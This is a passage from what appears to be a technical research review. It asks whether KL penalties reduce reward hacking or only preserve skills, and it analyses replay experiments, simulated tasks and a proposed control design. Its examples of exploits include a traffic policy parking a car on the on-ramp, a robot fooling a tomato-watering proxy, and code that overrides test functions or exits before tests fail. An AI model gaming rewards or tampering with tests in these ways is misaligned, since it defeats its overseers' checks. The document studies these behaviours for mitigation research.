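| Programming, Llama-3.2-3B | 9.1 / 6.6 | 45.8 / 42.4 | 60.5 / 59.6 |
| Cryptarithm, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.2 / 1.7 | 31.5 / 59.9 | 31.8 / 58.6 |

On mathematics, replay cut Qwen3-8B's unrecovered loss by 13 points, but it also reduced the attained gain, which offset about half of that improvement. For Llama, these effects nearly cancelled, so accuracy barely changed, and an experimenter who measured only final accuracy would have missed a large improvement in retention.

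The loss measure can understate the forgetting of solutions that a model rarely finds. On Cryptarithm, standard training had almost no unrecovered loss, yet the researchers attribute its early stall to forgetting. The model lost solutions it had found only occasionally, and then never sampled a correct answer to learn from. If a model's success rate on a problem falls from 2% to zero, the measure records a loss of only 2 points, even though the model can no longer solve the problem.

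Shen and colleagues therefore also report pass@64, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics, it fell from 77.3% to 68.8% under standard training, but only to 75.5% with replay. The measure is less informative on their logic puzzles, in which the model must say which of three to seven people are liars, because random guessing would score about 78% and the untrained model scored 76.4%.

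The comparison of replay with a KL penalty tested the penalty at β = 0.001 and β = 0.01. On mathematics, the penalty left more forgetting than replay did. Both strengths also held back learning, and neither matched replay's final accuracy. On programming, the stronger penalty preserved most of the starting model's pass@64, but the model gained much less from training.

The researchers attribute the difference to what the starting model could already do. It solved 81% to 86% of programming problems within 64 attempts, so the reference could already produce most of the solutions worth keeping. On mathematics, it solved only 60% to 77%. A fixed reference cannot protect a solution that the model discovers during training, and may pull the model away from it. Replay can preserve these new solutions because its buffer grows as the model learns.

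Standard training on mathematics collapsed at the two highest learning rates, and a KL penalty did not reliably prevent this. Training with replay stayed stable, so some of replay's benefit may come from steadier optimisation rather than retention. Both KL penalties were weak. Stronger ones might have preserved more skills, but the model would presumably have learned less.

Reward gaming could also explain part of any decline in the programming results. The models were trained on MBPP, the benchmark whose original tests accepted many wrong programs in Zhang's experiment, but were evaluated with stricter tests. The mathematics and puzzle results are more reliable evidence about skill retention.

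### What a buffer of successes would rehearse

These experiments cannot show whether an anchor suppresses exploits, because with no exploit available, the gaming rate is zero with or without the anchor. A large retention benefit in NetHack also does not imply a large one in a coding environment with an open loophole, where the model is given complete problems from the first step and has no distant levels to forget how to play.

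Replay would be risky in such an environment, and Shen and colleagues' selection method would increase the risk. In the earlier two-prompt example, the reference passes the solvable prompt 20.1% of the time and the unsolvable one 0.1% of the time, and about 1% of its rewarded responses are exploits. The replay scheme picks a prompt with a weight of one minus its pass rate, then picks a stored success for that prompt. Once the buffer contains a single exploit for the unsolvable prompt, the weights are 0.799 for the solvable prompt and 0.999 for the unsolvable one. About 56% of the replayed responses would then be exploits, ignoring the pause after each replay.

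Favouring rare successes in replay makes sense when every success is genuine. But if models cheat mostly on problems they cannot solve, the rare successes are the ones most likely to be fake. Replay would then preserve the exploit as effectively as it preserves a skill, and gaming could rise even while unrecovered loss fell.

Experimenters could avoid this by filling the buffer from a run where the exploit was unavailable, so that it contains only honest solutions. Replay still would not test retention alone, because making an honest solution to a prompt more likely leaves less probability for an exploit on the same prompt, which could suppress gaming directly. A cleaner control would replay examples that exercise old skills but are unrelated to the rewarded task.

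## Pretraining replay as a control arm

A language model's pretraining text is a natural source of such examples. Suppose experimenters train a policy without a KL penalty but replay some of this text in every update. This rehearses old skills without directly penalising movement on the rewarded task. If the policy keeps its skills but games the reward as much as a plain run does, retention doesn't explain why a run with the KL penalty games less. If it games as little as the run with the penalty, retention is enough to explain the difference, without assuming that the penalty acts on the exploit itself.

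Ouyang and colleagues combined the anchor and replay in a single objective for InstructGPT:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] + γ · E_pre[ ln π(z) ]

The first average, over prompts x and the policy's responses y, is the anchored objective. The second is over passages z from GPT-3's pretraining data, and γ sets the strength of the replay. Setting γ to zero removes the replay, setting β to zero removes the anchor, and setting both to zero leaves training on the reward alone.

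If a network could set its behaviour on each input separately, replay would have no effect on gaming. The replay loss and the reward are averaged over different inputs, so without a KL penalty (β = 0) the best policy would still put all its probability on the highest-scoring responses to the rewarded prompts, even if those were exploits. In a real network, replay affects gaming because the same parameters handle both kinds of input. A KL penalty directly changes which policy is optimal on the rewarded prompts.

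*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyses replay in a simple model with one old behaviour and one new one. Under supervised training on the new behaviour alone, the old behaviour's share of the output falls to zero. When a fraction λ of the training examples come from the old behaviour, it keeps a share of exactly λ. But if training minimises the KL divergence from the policy to a target that already includes the old behaviour, as some anchored training does, replay doesn't change the optimum and only stops the old behaviour from dropping out of small batches by chance. InstructGPT's pretraining term resembles the supervised case, because it rewards the policy for predicting pretraining text.

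### A stronger penalty or more old text

The table shows how the pretraining term affected the benchmark scores of the largest InstructGPT model (175 billion parameters) when the prompt included a few worked examples. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Before reinforcement learning | Anchor | Anchor plus replay |
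|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

With a KL penalty of β = 0.02, reinforcement learning still lowered the SQuADv2 score by about 14 points. Adding pretraining replay at γ = 27.8, with eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning episode, recovered those points.

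Ouyang and colleagues then tested whether a stronger KL penalty could replace replay. They varied the replay coefficient γ and the KL coefficient β in turn, using a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The model regained its lost performance on SQuADv2 and DROP when γ was 20 or above, and the reward on validation prompts fell very little at a well-chosen γ. With replay off, they raised β as high as 2.0, a hundred times the default, but the scores never fully recovered and the reward fell substantially.

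The choice of reference model doesn't seem to explain the failure. This sweep used the pretrained GPT model, and anchoring to the model from which reinforcement learning started gave similar results. More likely, the penalty failed because it applied only to responses to the training prompts, much as the NetHack agent's penalty did not cover Sokoban early in training.

Given this history, an anchor, however strong it is, may retain less than replay does, so experimenters should weaken the replay to match the anchor.

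Another sweep in the same work, closer to the control itself, varied β with replay switched on and collected human ratings of the responses. Ratings were poor at β = 0 and β = 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. If the KL penalty had only preserved the skills that replay preserves, removing it should have barely lowered the ratings.

That result suggests the anchor had some other benefit, but not that the benefit was exploit suppression, because human ratings don't measure how often a model games its reward. The unanchored model may have over-optimised the reward model, or its training may have been unstable. It may also have forgotten something that replay did not cover, such as how to follow instructions. InstructGPT learned this from human demonstrations after pretraining, and general web text offers little practice at it.

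### Penalties, replay and averaged weights

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured how much reward each of several methods gives up to prevent forgetting. They tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small language model whose pretraining data is public, to follow instructions, then trained it to score well with a reward model for helpful and harmless answers. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined.

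One experiment tested KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 with PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT. A larger penalty reduced forgetting only partially and also lowered the reward the model reached. With penalties below 0.05, across more than 20 runs, the model collapsed before reaching the highest possible reward, sometimes refusing to answer or breaking off mid-sentence. The experiment therefore lacks a stable run without an anchor, which the control would need.

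Weight averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and old skills than any of the three KL penalties. It combines the parameters before reinforcement learning, θ₀, with those after it, θ, as (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ, with no further training. Varying α from 0 to 1 produces a range of models. Averaging also beat nearly all the other methods that used no pretraining data, including early stopping and penalties on weight changes.

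Lin and colleagues tested replay by adding pretraining text to the alignment data, using from a quarter to four times as much pretraining text as alignment data. Replay beat weight averaging on reading comprehension but lost to it on common-sense reasoning and translation. They think the replayed text covered too few skills. The largest mixture contained 1.6 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the pretraining data.

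These experiments don't directly compare replay with a KL penalty, because they used a different training algorithm for each. The replay experiments used rejection sampling, in which the model was trained on the highest-reward response of 32 sampled for each prompt. The researchers first ran this procedure without replay and saved the selected responses. They then trained the starting model on those responses, with pretraining text mixed in. Any exploit the first run found would already be in the training data for every replay run. The design is reasonable for measuring forgetting, but it can't show whether replay keeps a policy from discovering an exploit.

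These trade-offs are also measured with the proxy reward, so a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model while keeping its reading comprehension would look like an excellent compromise.

Weight averaging would be a poor substitute for replay in the control. It shrinks every change from training, including any learned exploit, so a lower gaming rate would be as hard to interpret as it is with a KL penalty.

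### What developers replay now

Replay is still in use, though developers often select the data more carefully. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes adding a pretraining-style loss on hand-selected, high-quality samples during reinforcement learning to prevent forgetting. It also credits the loss with reducing overfitting to the training tasks and improving generalisation, so an experimenter using replay to isolate retention would have to rule out those benefits.

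The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture of the base model's original post-training data and new examples that the unmodified base model generated. This avoids two problems with pretraining text. Many developers do not publish it, and it may not exercise the skills a model learned later.

Generated examples need some care, because they can turn replay into an anchor. If the reference writes responses y to a set of prompts x, then

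E[ ln π(y|x) ] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π) + constant

so training the policy to predict those responses is the same as penalising KL(π_ref ‖ π), the opposite direction from the usual anchor, on those prompts. On unrelated prompts, this simply rehearses old behaviour. On the rewarded prompts, it would hold the policy close to the reference in exactly the situations where the exploit is available, and the control would contain the treatment it is meant to exclude.

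The amount of replay does not reliably indicate how much skill it preserves. *CapTrack* (2026) compared training on legal text with and without general replay data, holding the training budget fixed. Replay had mixed effects on forgetting, which varied with the model, the skill and the training method. Two experiments that both use 10% replay could therefore preserve quite different amounts of skill.

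In some settings, there may be little forgetting to prevent. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning across tasks and models, and Shenfeld and colleagues found something similar. If a run without an anchor keeps all the relevant skills when the exploit is closed, an anchor cannot be reducing gaming by preventing general forgetting, and experimenters can skip the replay arm.

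### Matching the retained skill

The control needs four kinds of run: one with neither a KL penalty nor pretraining replay, one with only the penalty, one with only replay, and one with both. All four should leave the reward exploit available, start from the same model, and use the same prompts, learning rate and number of reinforcement learning updates. The experimenter then sets the replay strength so that the replay-only run retains as much skill as the penalty-only run.

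The replay arm should match the KL arm's retention of the skill that the model could use instead of the exploit. Forgetting how to program could lead a coding model to tamper with tests, but forgetting how to translate French would not. The replayed text should therefore include ordinary code, though not the rewarded problems or their solutions. Experimenters can measure retention on separate programming problems with a tamper-proof grader. They should report results separately for problems the reference model could already solve, so that new learning does not hide losses.

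Experimenters should match the replay and KL runs on retained skill with the exploit closed, because gaming can itself displace skill. If they matched the runs with the exploit open and the replay run gamed heavily, the model's programming skill would deteriorate from lack of practice, and they would have to strengthen the replay to compensate. The stronger replay might then interfere with learning from the reward, lowering the gaming rate for reasons unrelated to retention.

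For example, suppose the reference solves 50% of the separate problems. After training with the exploit closed, the plain policy solves 38% and the anchored one 47%. Replay gives 43% at γ = 5, 46% at γ = 10 and 49% at γ = 20. By linear interpolation, replay matches the anchored policy at γ of about 13. The experimenters fix that value, confirm it with new random seeds, and only then open the exploit.

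Matching only the final scores could hide a difference earlier in training, when the policy first discovers the exploit. *Replay on Demand* (2026) describes a way to vary replay during continued pretraining by choosing old and new examples for each batch according to how much the model could still improve on them. Experimenters could adapt this method to match the anchored run's retention throughout training. They would need to record the replay schedule with the exploit closed and reuse it unchanged with the exploit open, or gaming would again affect the amount of replay.

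The table shows what different explanations of the anchor's benefit predict. Each cell gives the gaming rate, then the true reward. The predictions assume the anchor isn't strong enough to prevent learning.

| Explanation | Plain | Anchor | Matched replay | Anchor plus replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention alone | High, low | Low, high | Low, high | Low, high |
| Suppression alone | High, low | Low, high | High, low | Low, high |
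| Retention and suppression | High, low | Low, high | Intermediate for both | Low, high |
| Less movement from the reference | High, low | Low, high | Depends on KL | Low, high |

Suppose the plain policy exploits the reward in 80% of responses and the anchored policy does so in 20%, a reduction of 60 percentage points. If the replay policy exploits it in 74%, replay has reproduced a tenth of that reduction. If the rate is 26%, replay has reproduced nine tenths. The experimenters should decide in advance how close two rates must be to count as equal. With only a few noisy runs, failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence that the rates are equal.

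A high gaming rate under replay is easier to interpret than a low one. If tests show that the policy kept its programming skill but still gamed in 74% of responses, the skill alone was not enough to prevent gaming. A low rate is consistent with retained skill preventing gaming, but replay could also have reduced gaming in some other way.

Measuring true reward helps confirm the high-gaming result. Under the suppression explanation, the replay policy should earn little true reward when the exploit is open, because it doesn't use the skill it has kept. If the experimenters then get it to do the task without the exploit, for instance by giving it a few demonstrations, it should do about as well as the anchored policy.

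Comparing the replay run with the run that uses both replay and a KL penalty gives a second test, which doesn't depend on a precise match. If replay is strong enough that no measurable skill is lost, adding the penalty can't help by preserving that skill. If gaming still falls, the penalty must be reducing it in some other way. InstructGPT's β sweep was a comparison of this kind, but it didn't include a gaming rate or a check on instruction following.

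### When replay does more than rehearse

**Replay can limit KL.** Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting rises with KL on the new task. Replay might preserve old skills partly by keeping the policy from changing as much on that task. If so, it would limit reward gaming for the same reason that stopping early does. Matching policies on retained skill could even make this more likely, since two policies that have forgotten equally little may also have changed by about the same amount.

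Measuring KL on the rewarded prompts at every checkpoint lets experimenters compare reward exploitation at matched KL as well as at matched skill. The clearest result would come from a replay run that reaches the same KL as the run with neither replay nor a penalty, but keeps as much skill as the KL-penalized run. If this replay run shows as little reward exploitation as the KL-penalized run, staying close to the starting model is a poor explanation for the reduction, and skill retention becomes much more plausible.

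Replay adds compute and changes the updates. For InstructGPT, replaying eight pretraining examples per episode doubled the training time. With four examples, the model's predictions of pretraining text often got worse during training. Using thirty-two improved human ratings in preliminary experiments, but training took several times as long.

The extra gradients matter more than the extra time. Ouyang and colleagues added the reward and replay gradients together before each update and used Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients. A large replay gradient can therefore shrink the reward's part of the step, much as a lower learning rate would. This may partly explain why InstructGPT runs with replay were less sensitive to the learning rate than runs without it, all of which diverged above about 8 × 10⁻⁶.

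A placebo run can control for the extra compute that replay uses. It replays the same number of tokens, scaled to produce gradients of similar size, but uses text that exercises none of the relevant skills, such as prose in a language that the tasks never use. Experimenters should confirm that the placebo does not improve retention of programming. If it reduces gaming as much as real replay does, rehearsal isn't the cause of the reduction. Giving the plain run more reinforcement learning would also equalise compute, but it would make the comparison worse because the model would have longer to find the exploit.

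Replay may also keep the model's output more varied. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026), a method that reviews previously mastered problems kept the policy's entropy, a measure of that variety, higher than standard training did. More variety could help a policy find either legitimate solutions or exploits, so entropy is worth recording in every arm.

**Replay can inflate the retention score.** Pretraining data may contain the same problems that the experimenters use to measure retention. The replay policy would then get extra practice on them, and its score would overstate how much general skill it had kept. The experimenters would therefore set replay too weak, see too much gaming, and wrongly conclude that retaining skills was not enough to prevent it.

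Replaying text that doesn't overlap with the target task can still improve performance on that task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 million tokens from a target domain, such as mathematics or code. They kept the total number of training steps fixed by shortening pretraining to make room for replay. Mixing generic web text into fine-tuning improved predictions in the target domain, at best by as much as having 1.87 times the target data would have. Replay also raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success at web navigation by up to 4.5%.

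Kotha and Liang used supervised fine-tuning, so the effect may differ in reinforcement learning. If it carries over, replay could delay exploits by helping the policy earn more reward without exploiting flaws in the reward, even where there was no forgetting to prevent.

Experimenters can reduce the most obvious overlap by removing near-duplicates of the test problems from the replayed text, but using problems written after the text was collected is safer. They can also train a copy of the reference on the replay text without reinforcement learning. If its score on the separate problems rises, say from 50% to 54%, the text is improving skills as well as preserving them. To check whether the text also helps with the rewarded task, they can compare the replay and anchored policies on that task with the exploit closed.

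**Replayed text can describe the exploit.** Web pages and public code include advice on overriding test functions and examples of programs that exit before a test can fail. Replaying this text could make the policy use an exploit more often, and the experimenters could then wrongly conclude that retention does not help. *Echo Chamber* (2025) shows that reinforcement learning can amplify one pattern from a pretraining mixture. After reinforcement learning, small models pretrained on several mathematics datasets answered almost entirely in the code format of one dataset, except when the KL penalty was high.

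In InstructGPT, replay brought back unwanted behaviour along with useful skills. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, the 1.3-billion-parameter model gave true and informative answers to 52% of the questions after anchored training, but only 29% when replay was added. GPT-3 at the same size scored 19%. Replay lowered the largest model's score less, from 75% to 69%.

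Experimenters can search the replay text for the exploit and remove what they find, but a keyword search will miss paraphrases. A more direct check is to count how often the copy of the reference trained on replay text alone uses the exploit, and compare that with the original reference. Rare exploits require a large sample. If replay doubled the rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, 20,000 responses from each model would contain about 20 exploits for the original and 40 for the copy, which is just enough to detect the change.

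## Simulated control and human demonstrations: does any penalty strength work?

A simulator's programmers write both the proxy and the true reward, so they can calculate each exactly, which is difficult in the language-model experiments. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares ways of anchoring a policy on four simulated tasks.

In the traffic task, the policy drives a few of the cars on a highway with an on-ramp. The true reward is higher when commutes are shorter, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. A policy trained on the proxy parks a car on the ramp. Highway traffic then never slows for merging cars, and the cars stuck behind the parked one never arrive. In the pandemic task, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political downsides of some decisions. In the glucose task, it gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient,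 and the proxy puts the price of insulin ahead of the patient's health. The last task is a small gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes. Standing in a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered, and the proxy rewards the robot for that.

The traffic reference policy imitated a standard model of human driving, the glucose reference imitated a tuned controller, and the pandemic reference imitated a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies. For the gridworld reference, the researchers trained a policy on the true reward, then gave it a 10% chance of acting at random. In the first three tasks, training started from the reference policy.

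The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds (higher is better). For each penalty, it uses the strength that gave the highest true reward. Developers could not choose the strength this way outside a simulator.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no anchor | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
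| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on visited states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward, no anchor | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Laidlaw and colleagues did not measure skill loss. They define reward hacking as optimising a proxy and ending with a lower true reward than the reference policy. A policy that had forgotten how to merge would also meet that definition. The parked car shows that gaming occurred in the traffic task, but nobody checked whether the same policy could still merge.

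### Training on the true reward as a control

The researchers included the last row of the table as an upper limit on performance, but it also shows a policy trained without a penalty and with the exploit removed. This policy improved on the reference in the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks. Training without a penalty did not destroy the policy's skill when the reward was right, so general forgetting is a poor explanation for the collapse under the proxy reward.

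The researchers did not train an anchored policy on the true reward, which would have completed the two-by-two design. In the traffic task, the missing cell hardly matters. Commute times cannot be negative, so the true reward cannot rise above zero, and an anchor could have added at most 0.93 to the unanchored score of −0.93. Under the proxy, the KL penalty on actions added 56.05. The interaction is therefore at least 55.1, nearly the whole benefit. Some of it may still come from preserving skill, because a policy that parks on the ramp gets no practice at merging.

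In the gridworld, by contrast, a policy trained on the flawed proxy with the χ² penalty scored 9.17, higher than the 8.54 from training on the true reward. Suppressing exploits cannot by itself explain the higher score, because the true reward had nothing to exploit. Most likely, the policy also learned something from being anchored to the reference, which had already learned the task from the true reward.

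The size of these benefits is weak evidence about ordinary training, because Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the training settings mainly to make sure that unanchored policies would game the proxy.

### Penalising actions or visited states

An ordinary KL penalty compares only actions, so it does not directly penalise reaching states that the reference rarely visits. Suppose that at each step the reference has a 1% chance of choosing a dose that permanently sends the patient's glucose out of the healthy range, and training raises this chance to 2%. The KL divergence is only about 0.004 nats per step, but after 100 steps the chance that the patient has left the healthy range is 87% instead of 63%.

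The alternative is to penalise differences in where the two policies spend their time. A policy's occupancy measure, μ, is the share of time it spends in each state, or in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. It is impractical to calculate in a large simulator, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to tell the two policies' visits apart. That network's output approximates ln(μ_π/μ_ref), which is enough to estimate the penalty. They tried both KL and the χ² (chi-squared) divergence,

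χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_ref) = E[ μ_π/μ_ref − 1 ]

where the average is over the trained policy's visits. Compared with KL, χ² puts a much heavier penalty on visiting a rare state far more often.

They also proved that the χ² divergence limits the damage a proxy can do. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the reference's visits, and measure both rewards in standard deviations over those visits. If the policy does only things that the reference sometimes does, then

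gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [ gain in proxy reward − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

With r = 0.8, χ² = 4 and a proxy gain of 1.8, the true reward must rise by at least 0.75. With the same proxy gain at χ² = 9, the true reward is guaranteed only not to fall. The bound holds regardless of why the policy's behaviour changed, so it covers both skill loss and gaming but cannot distinguish them. The researchers proved that no such guarantee exists in general for penalties on actions.

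The choice of penalty made the most difference in the glucose task. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 14 strengths for the KL penalty on actions, and none beat the reference. When they applied KL to visited states and actions instead, three neighbouring strengths, from λ = 0.006 to 0.03, beat it. The best achieved about four fifths of the improvement from training on the true reward.

In the traffic task, a penalty on actions was enough. The policy scored −45.72 at β = 0.0001 and −1.33 at β = 0.00025, and it still beat the reference at 0.01, the strongest penalty tested. The pandemic task was much harder. Applying KL to visited states alone gave the best score of any penalty, −10.24, but this was only about a fifth of the way from the reference's score to that of the policy trained on the true reward.

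In the glucose task, a very strong penalty left policies worse than the reference, though it should have kept them close to it. At a strength of 0.6, policies scored −88.6 with the KL penalty on actions and −118.5 with the KL penalty on visited states and actions, compared with −72.6 for the reference. Gaming is an unlikely cause, because some weaker penalties left more room for it and gave better results. Noisy updates may have damaged the controller, which would be skill loss despite the penalty.

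How researchers implement the visited-state penalty also matters. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) reused the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks and found that a modified penalty gave better worst-case returns than the original.

Laidlaw and colleagues show that penalties on actions and on visited states are the same for a chatbot that writes one response per prompt, because a response does not affect which prompt comes next. The choice between the two penalties matters for agents whose actions change what they face later.

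### When a workable strength exists

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) asked whether any strength of a visited-state penalty could favour the right policy. They compared three fixed policies in each task. The frozen policy (F) learned in a version of the task without the exploit and then stopped training. The oracle policy (O) trained on the true reward, and the gaming policy (H, for hacking) trained on the proxy.

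Let J be a policy's return under the proxy and D its divergence from the frozen policy. The anchored objective gives each policy a score of J − λD, and the frozen policy's D is zero. The oracle beats the frozen policy if

J_O − λD_O > J_F, which means λ < (J_O − J_F)/D_O

The oracle beats the gaming policy if

J_O − λD_O > J_H − λD_H, which means λ(D_H − D_O) > J_H − J_O

When the gaming policy is farther from the frozen policy than the oracle is, D_H − D_O is positive, and dividing by it gives a lower limit on λ. Together, the two conditions are

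(J_H − J_O)/(D_H − D_O) < λ < (J_O − J_F)/D_O

If the gaming policy earns more proxy reward than the oracle and is no farther from the reference policy, no positive λ works, because the penalty never lowers the gaming policy's score more than it lowers the oracle's.

Suppose the frozen policy's return is 10, the oracle's is 14 and the gaming policy's is 30, and the oracle's divergence is 2. The upper limit on λ is (14 − 10)/2 = 2. If the gaming policy's divergence is 5, the lower limit is (30 − 14)/(5 − 2), or about 5.3, so no λ satisfies both conditions. If its divergence is 20, the lower limit is (30 − 14)/(20 − 2), or about 0.89, so any λ between about 0.89 and 2 works. The table shows the scores at several values of λ.

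| λ | Frozen | Oracle | Gaming, D_H = 5 | Gaming, D_H = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 13 | 27.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 25 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 15 | −30 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 5 | −70 |

At D_H = 5, the gaming policy wins until the penalty is strong enough for the frozen policy to win, so the oracle does not win at any penalty strength. At D_H = 20, the oracle wins at λ = 1.

The two limits leave room for a workable λ exactly when

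(J_O − J_F)/D_O > (J_H − J_F)/D_H

In other words, honest improvement has to yield more proxy reward per unit of distance than gaming does. In the example, honest improvement yields 2 per unit, while gaming yields 4 at the shorter distance and 1 at the longer one. The two rates are equal at D_H = 10. An anchor is therefore most useful when exploits need very unusual behaviour and the intended behaviour is already close to the reference.

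### Feasible strengths in four gridworlds

Opryshko and colleagues checked these conditions in four small gridworlds. In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upward but gets a spurious reward for pushing it down. In Absent Supervisor, the shortest path crosses a forbidden cell, and the proxy reward penalises crossing it only when a supervisor is present. In Tomato Watering, a bucket, rather than a sprinkler, makes the tomatoes look watered. In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent should collect diamonds, but it can flip a switch that increases the reward for rocks.

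The table gives the share of ten seeds in which some positive λ ranked the oracle above both other policies.

| How the policies choose actions | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

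Both methods choose actions using the same learned estimates of each action's value. Softmax gives higher-valued actions a higher probability, while the other method takes the highest-valued action except for a 5% chance of a random one. The choice of method changed the feasible share from 0% to 60% in Box Moving and from 100% to 40% in Absent Supervisor, so the percentages depend on more than the task. The λ that worked may also have differed between seeds, and a developer would need one value that works across them.

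A more basic limit is that Opryshko and colleagues ranked three finished policies and did not train any with the anchor. Real training can reach other policies, including one that improves on the frozen policy without matching the oracle or gaming much, so a seed with no feasible λ could still benefit from an anchor. A λ that ranks the oracle first among the three could also rank a fourth policy that games the proxy above it. The calculation compares only the end points of training, so it does not measure forgetting along the way.

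The tomato results probably differ because the two studies used different references. Laidlaw and colleagues actually trained anchored policies on their version of the task and improved the true reward from 5.86 to 9.17. Their reference had learned from the true reward and mainly needed to stop acting at random, so the best honest policy was probably close to it. The frozen policy of Opryshko and colleagues came from a version without the bucket, so the oracle may have had to move farther from it. The two versions of the task also differ in other ways, so this is only a likely explanation.

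Opryshko and colleagues also ran unanchored experiments that bear on skill loss. Besides the gridworlds, they used three simulated robots with planted flaws in their rewards. One was a robot arm that could earn a bonus by holding its tip in a small region. On these tasks, policies that kept training on the true reward did much better than frozen ones. So, as in the traffic simulator, unanchored training improved performance when the exploit earned no extra reward.

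They then kept training policies on a learned model of the reward, which was frozen before the policies discovered the exploit. These policies matched the oracle's true performance in five of the seven tasks, again without an anchor. This is further evidence that the main problem in those five tasks was the reward rather than forgetting. But in Absent Supervisor, true performance collapsed because the learned reward model was inaccurate, and in Tomato Watering, the policies gamed the reward.

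### Driving like people

Driving researchers use anchors for a different reason. A policy that learns to drive through self-play, in which every car in the simulator runs the same policy, may develop habits that do not work around people. For example, it can pass very close to other cars because its copies have learned to handle close passes.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, added a KL penalty for diverging from a policy that imitated 30 minutes of human driving. They trained on 200 recorded traffic scenes. A car received a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and was removed from the scene if it collided or left the road. Some policies trained among copies of themselves, and others trained among replays of recorded human traffic. Cornelisse and Vinitsky then tested the policies on 10,000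 new scenes, first among copies of themselves and then with one car driving among human replays.

| Training partners | Anchor | Collisions among copies | Collisions among human replays | Goals reached among human replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | No | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| Copies | Yes | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |
| Human replays | No | 13.2% | 19.5% | 71.7% |
| Human replays | Yes | 10.3% | 11.4% | 72.7% |

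When driving among copies of themselves, policies trained through self-play reached their goals about as often without the anchor (85.7%) as with it (86.7%). The anchor made a large difference when they drove among human replays. The unanchored policy could clearly drive, but it had learned to do so among copies of itself rather than among humans.

The bottom half of the table is a rough version of the closed column, because a policy trained among human replays cannot learn to rely on its copies' cooperation. For these policies, the anchor still lowered collisions among human replays by about 8 percentage points, compared with about 13 for the self-play policies. So nearly two thirds of its benefit remained when policies could not learn to rely on copies. On the 200 training scenes, only about a third remained. The anchor seems both to correct habits from self-play and to help policies generalise,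 but the comparison is imperfect because training among replays controlled only one car at a time and so produced different experience.

The anchored self-play policy left the road more often than the unanchored one, in 9.3% of cases versus 7.0%, when driving in new scenes alongside replayed human drivers. Cornelisse and Vinitsky found that off-road driving increased with the strength of the penalty, which they attribute to the policy copying the imitator's mistakes.

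Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested the same idea with 20 billion steps of self-play. The reward was 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. An anchor made from 30 minutes of human driving cut the rate of collisions the policy caused among replayed human drivers from 2.1% to 0.7%. It did not raise the share of trips completed without colliding or leaving the road, which was 97% either way, partly because the anchored policy left the road more often.

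The anchor must have supplied human driving habits that the reward did not, because these policies started from scratch and had no earlier human-like driving to retain. Most of their competence must have come from reinforcement learning rather than the imitator, which completed only 37% of its trips safely.

The clearest of these habits was patience. The anchored policy took 64 steps on average to finish an episode, and the unanchored one took 38. Cornelisse and colleagues discounted future reward by 1% per step, so a goal reached at step 38 was worth about 0.68 at the start of the episode, and one reached at step 64 about 0.53. By this rough estimate, driving at a more human pace reduced the anchored policy's discounted goal reward by nearly a quarter. That resembles exploit suppression, although a car that rushes to its destination still does part of the intended task.

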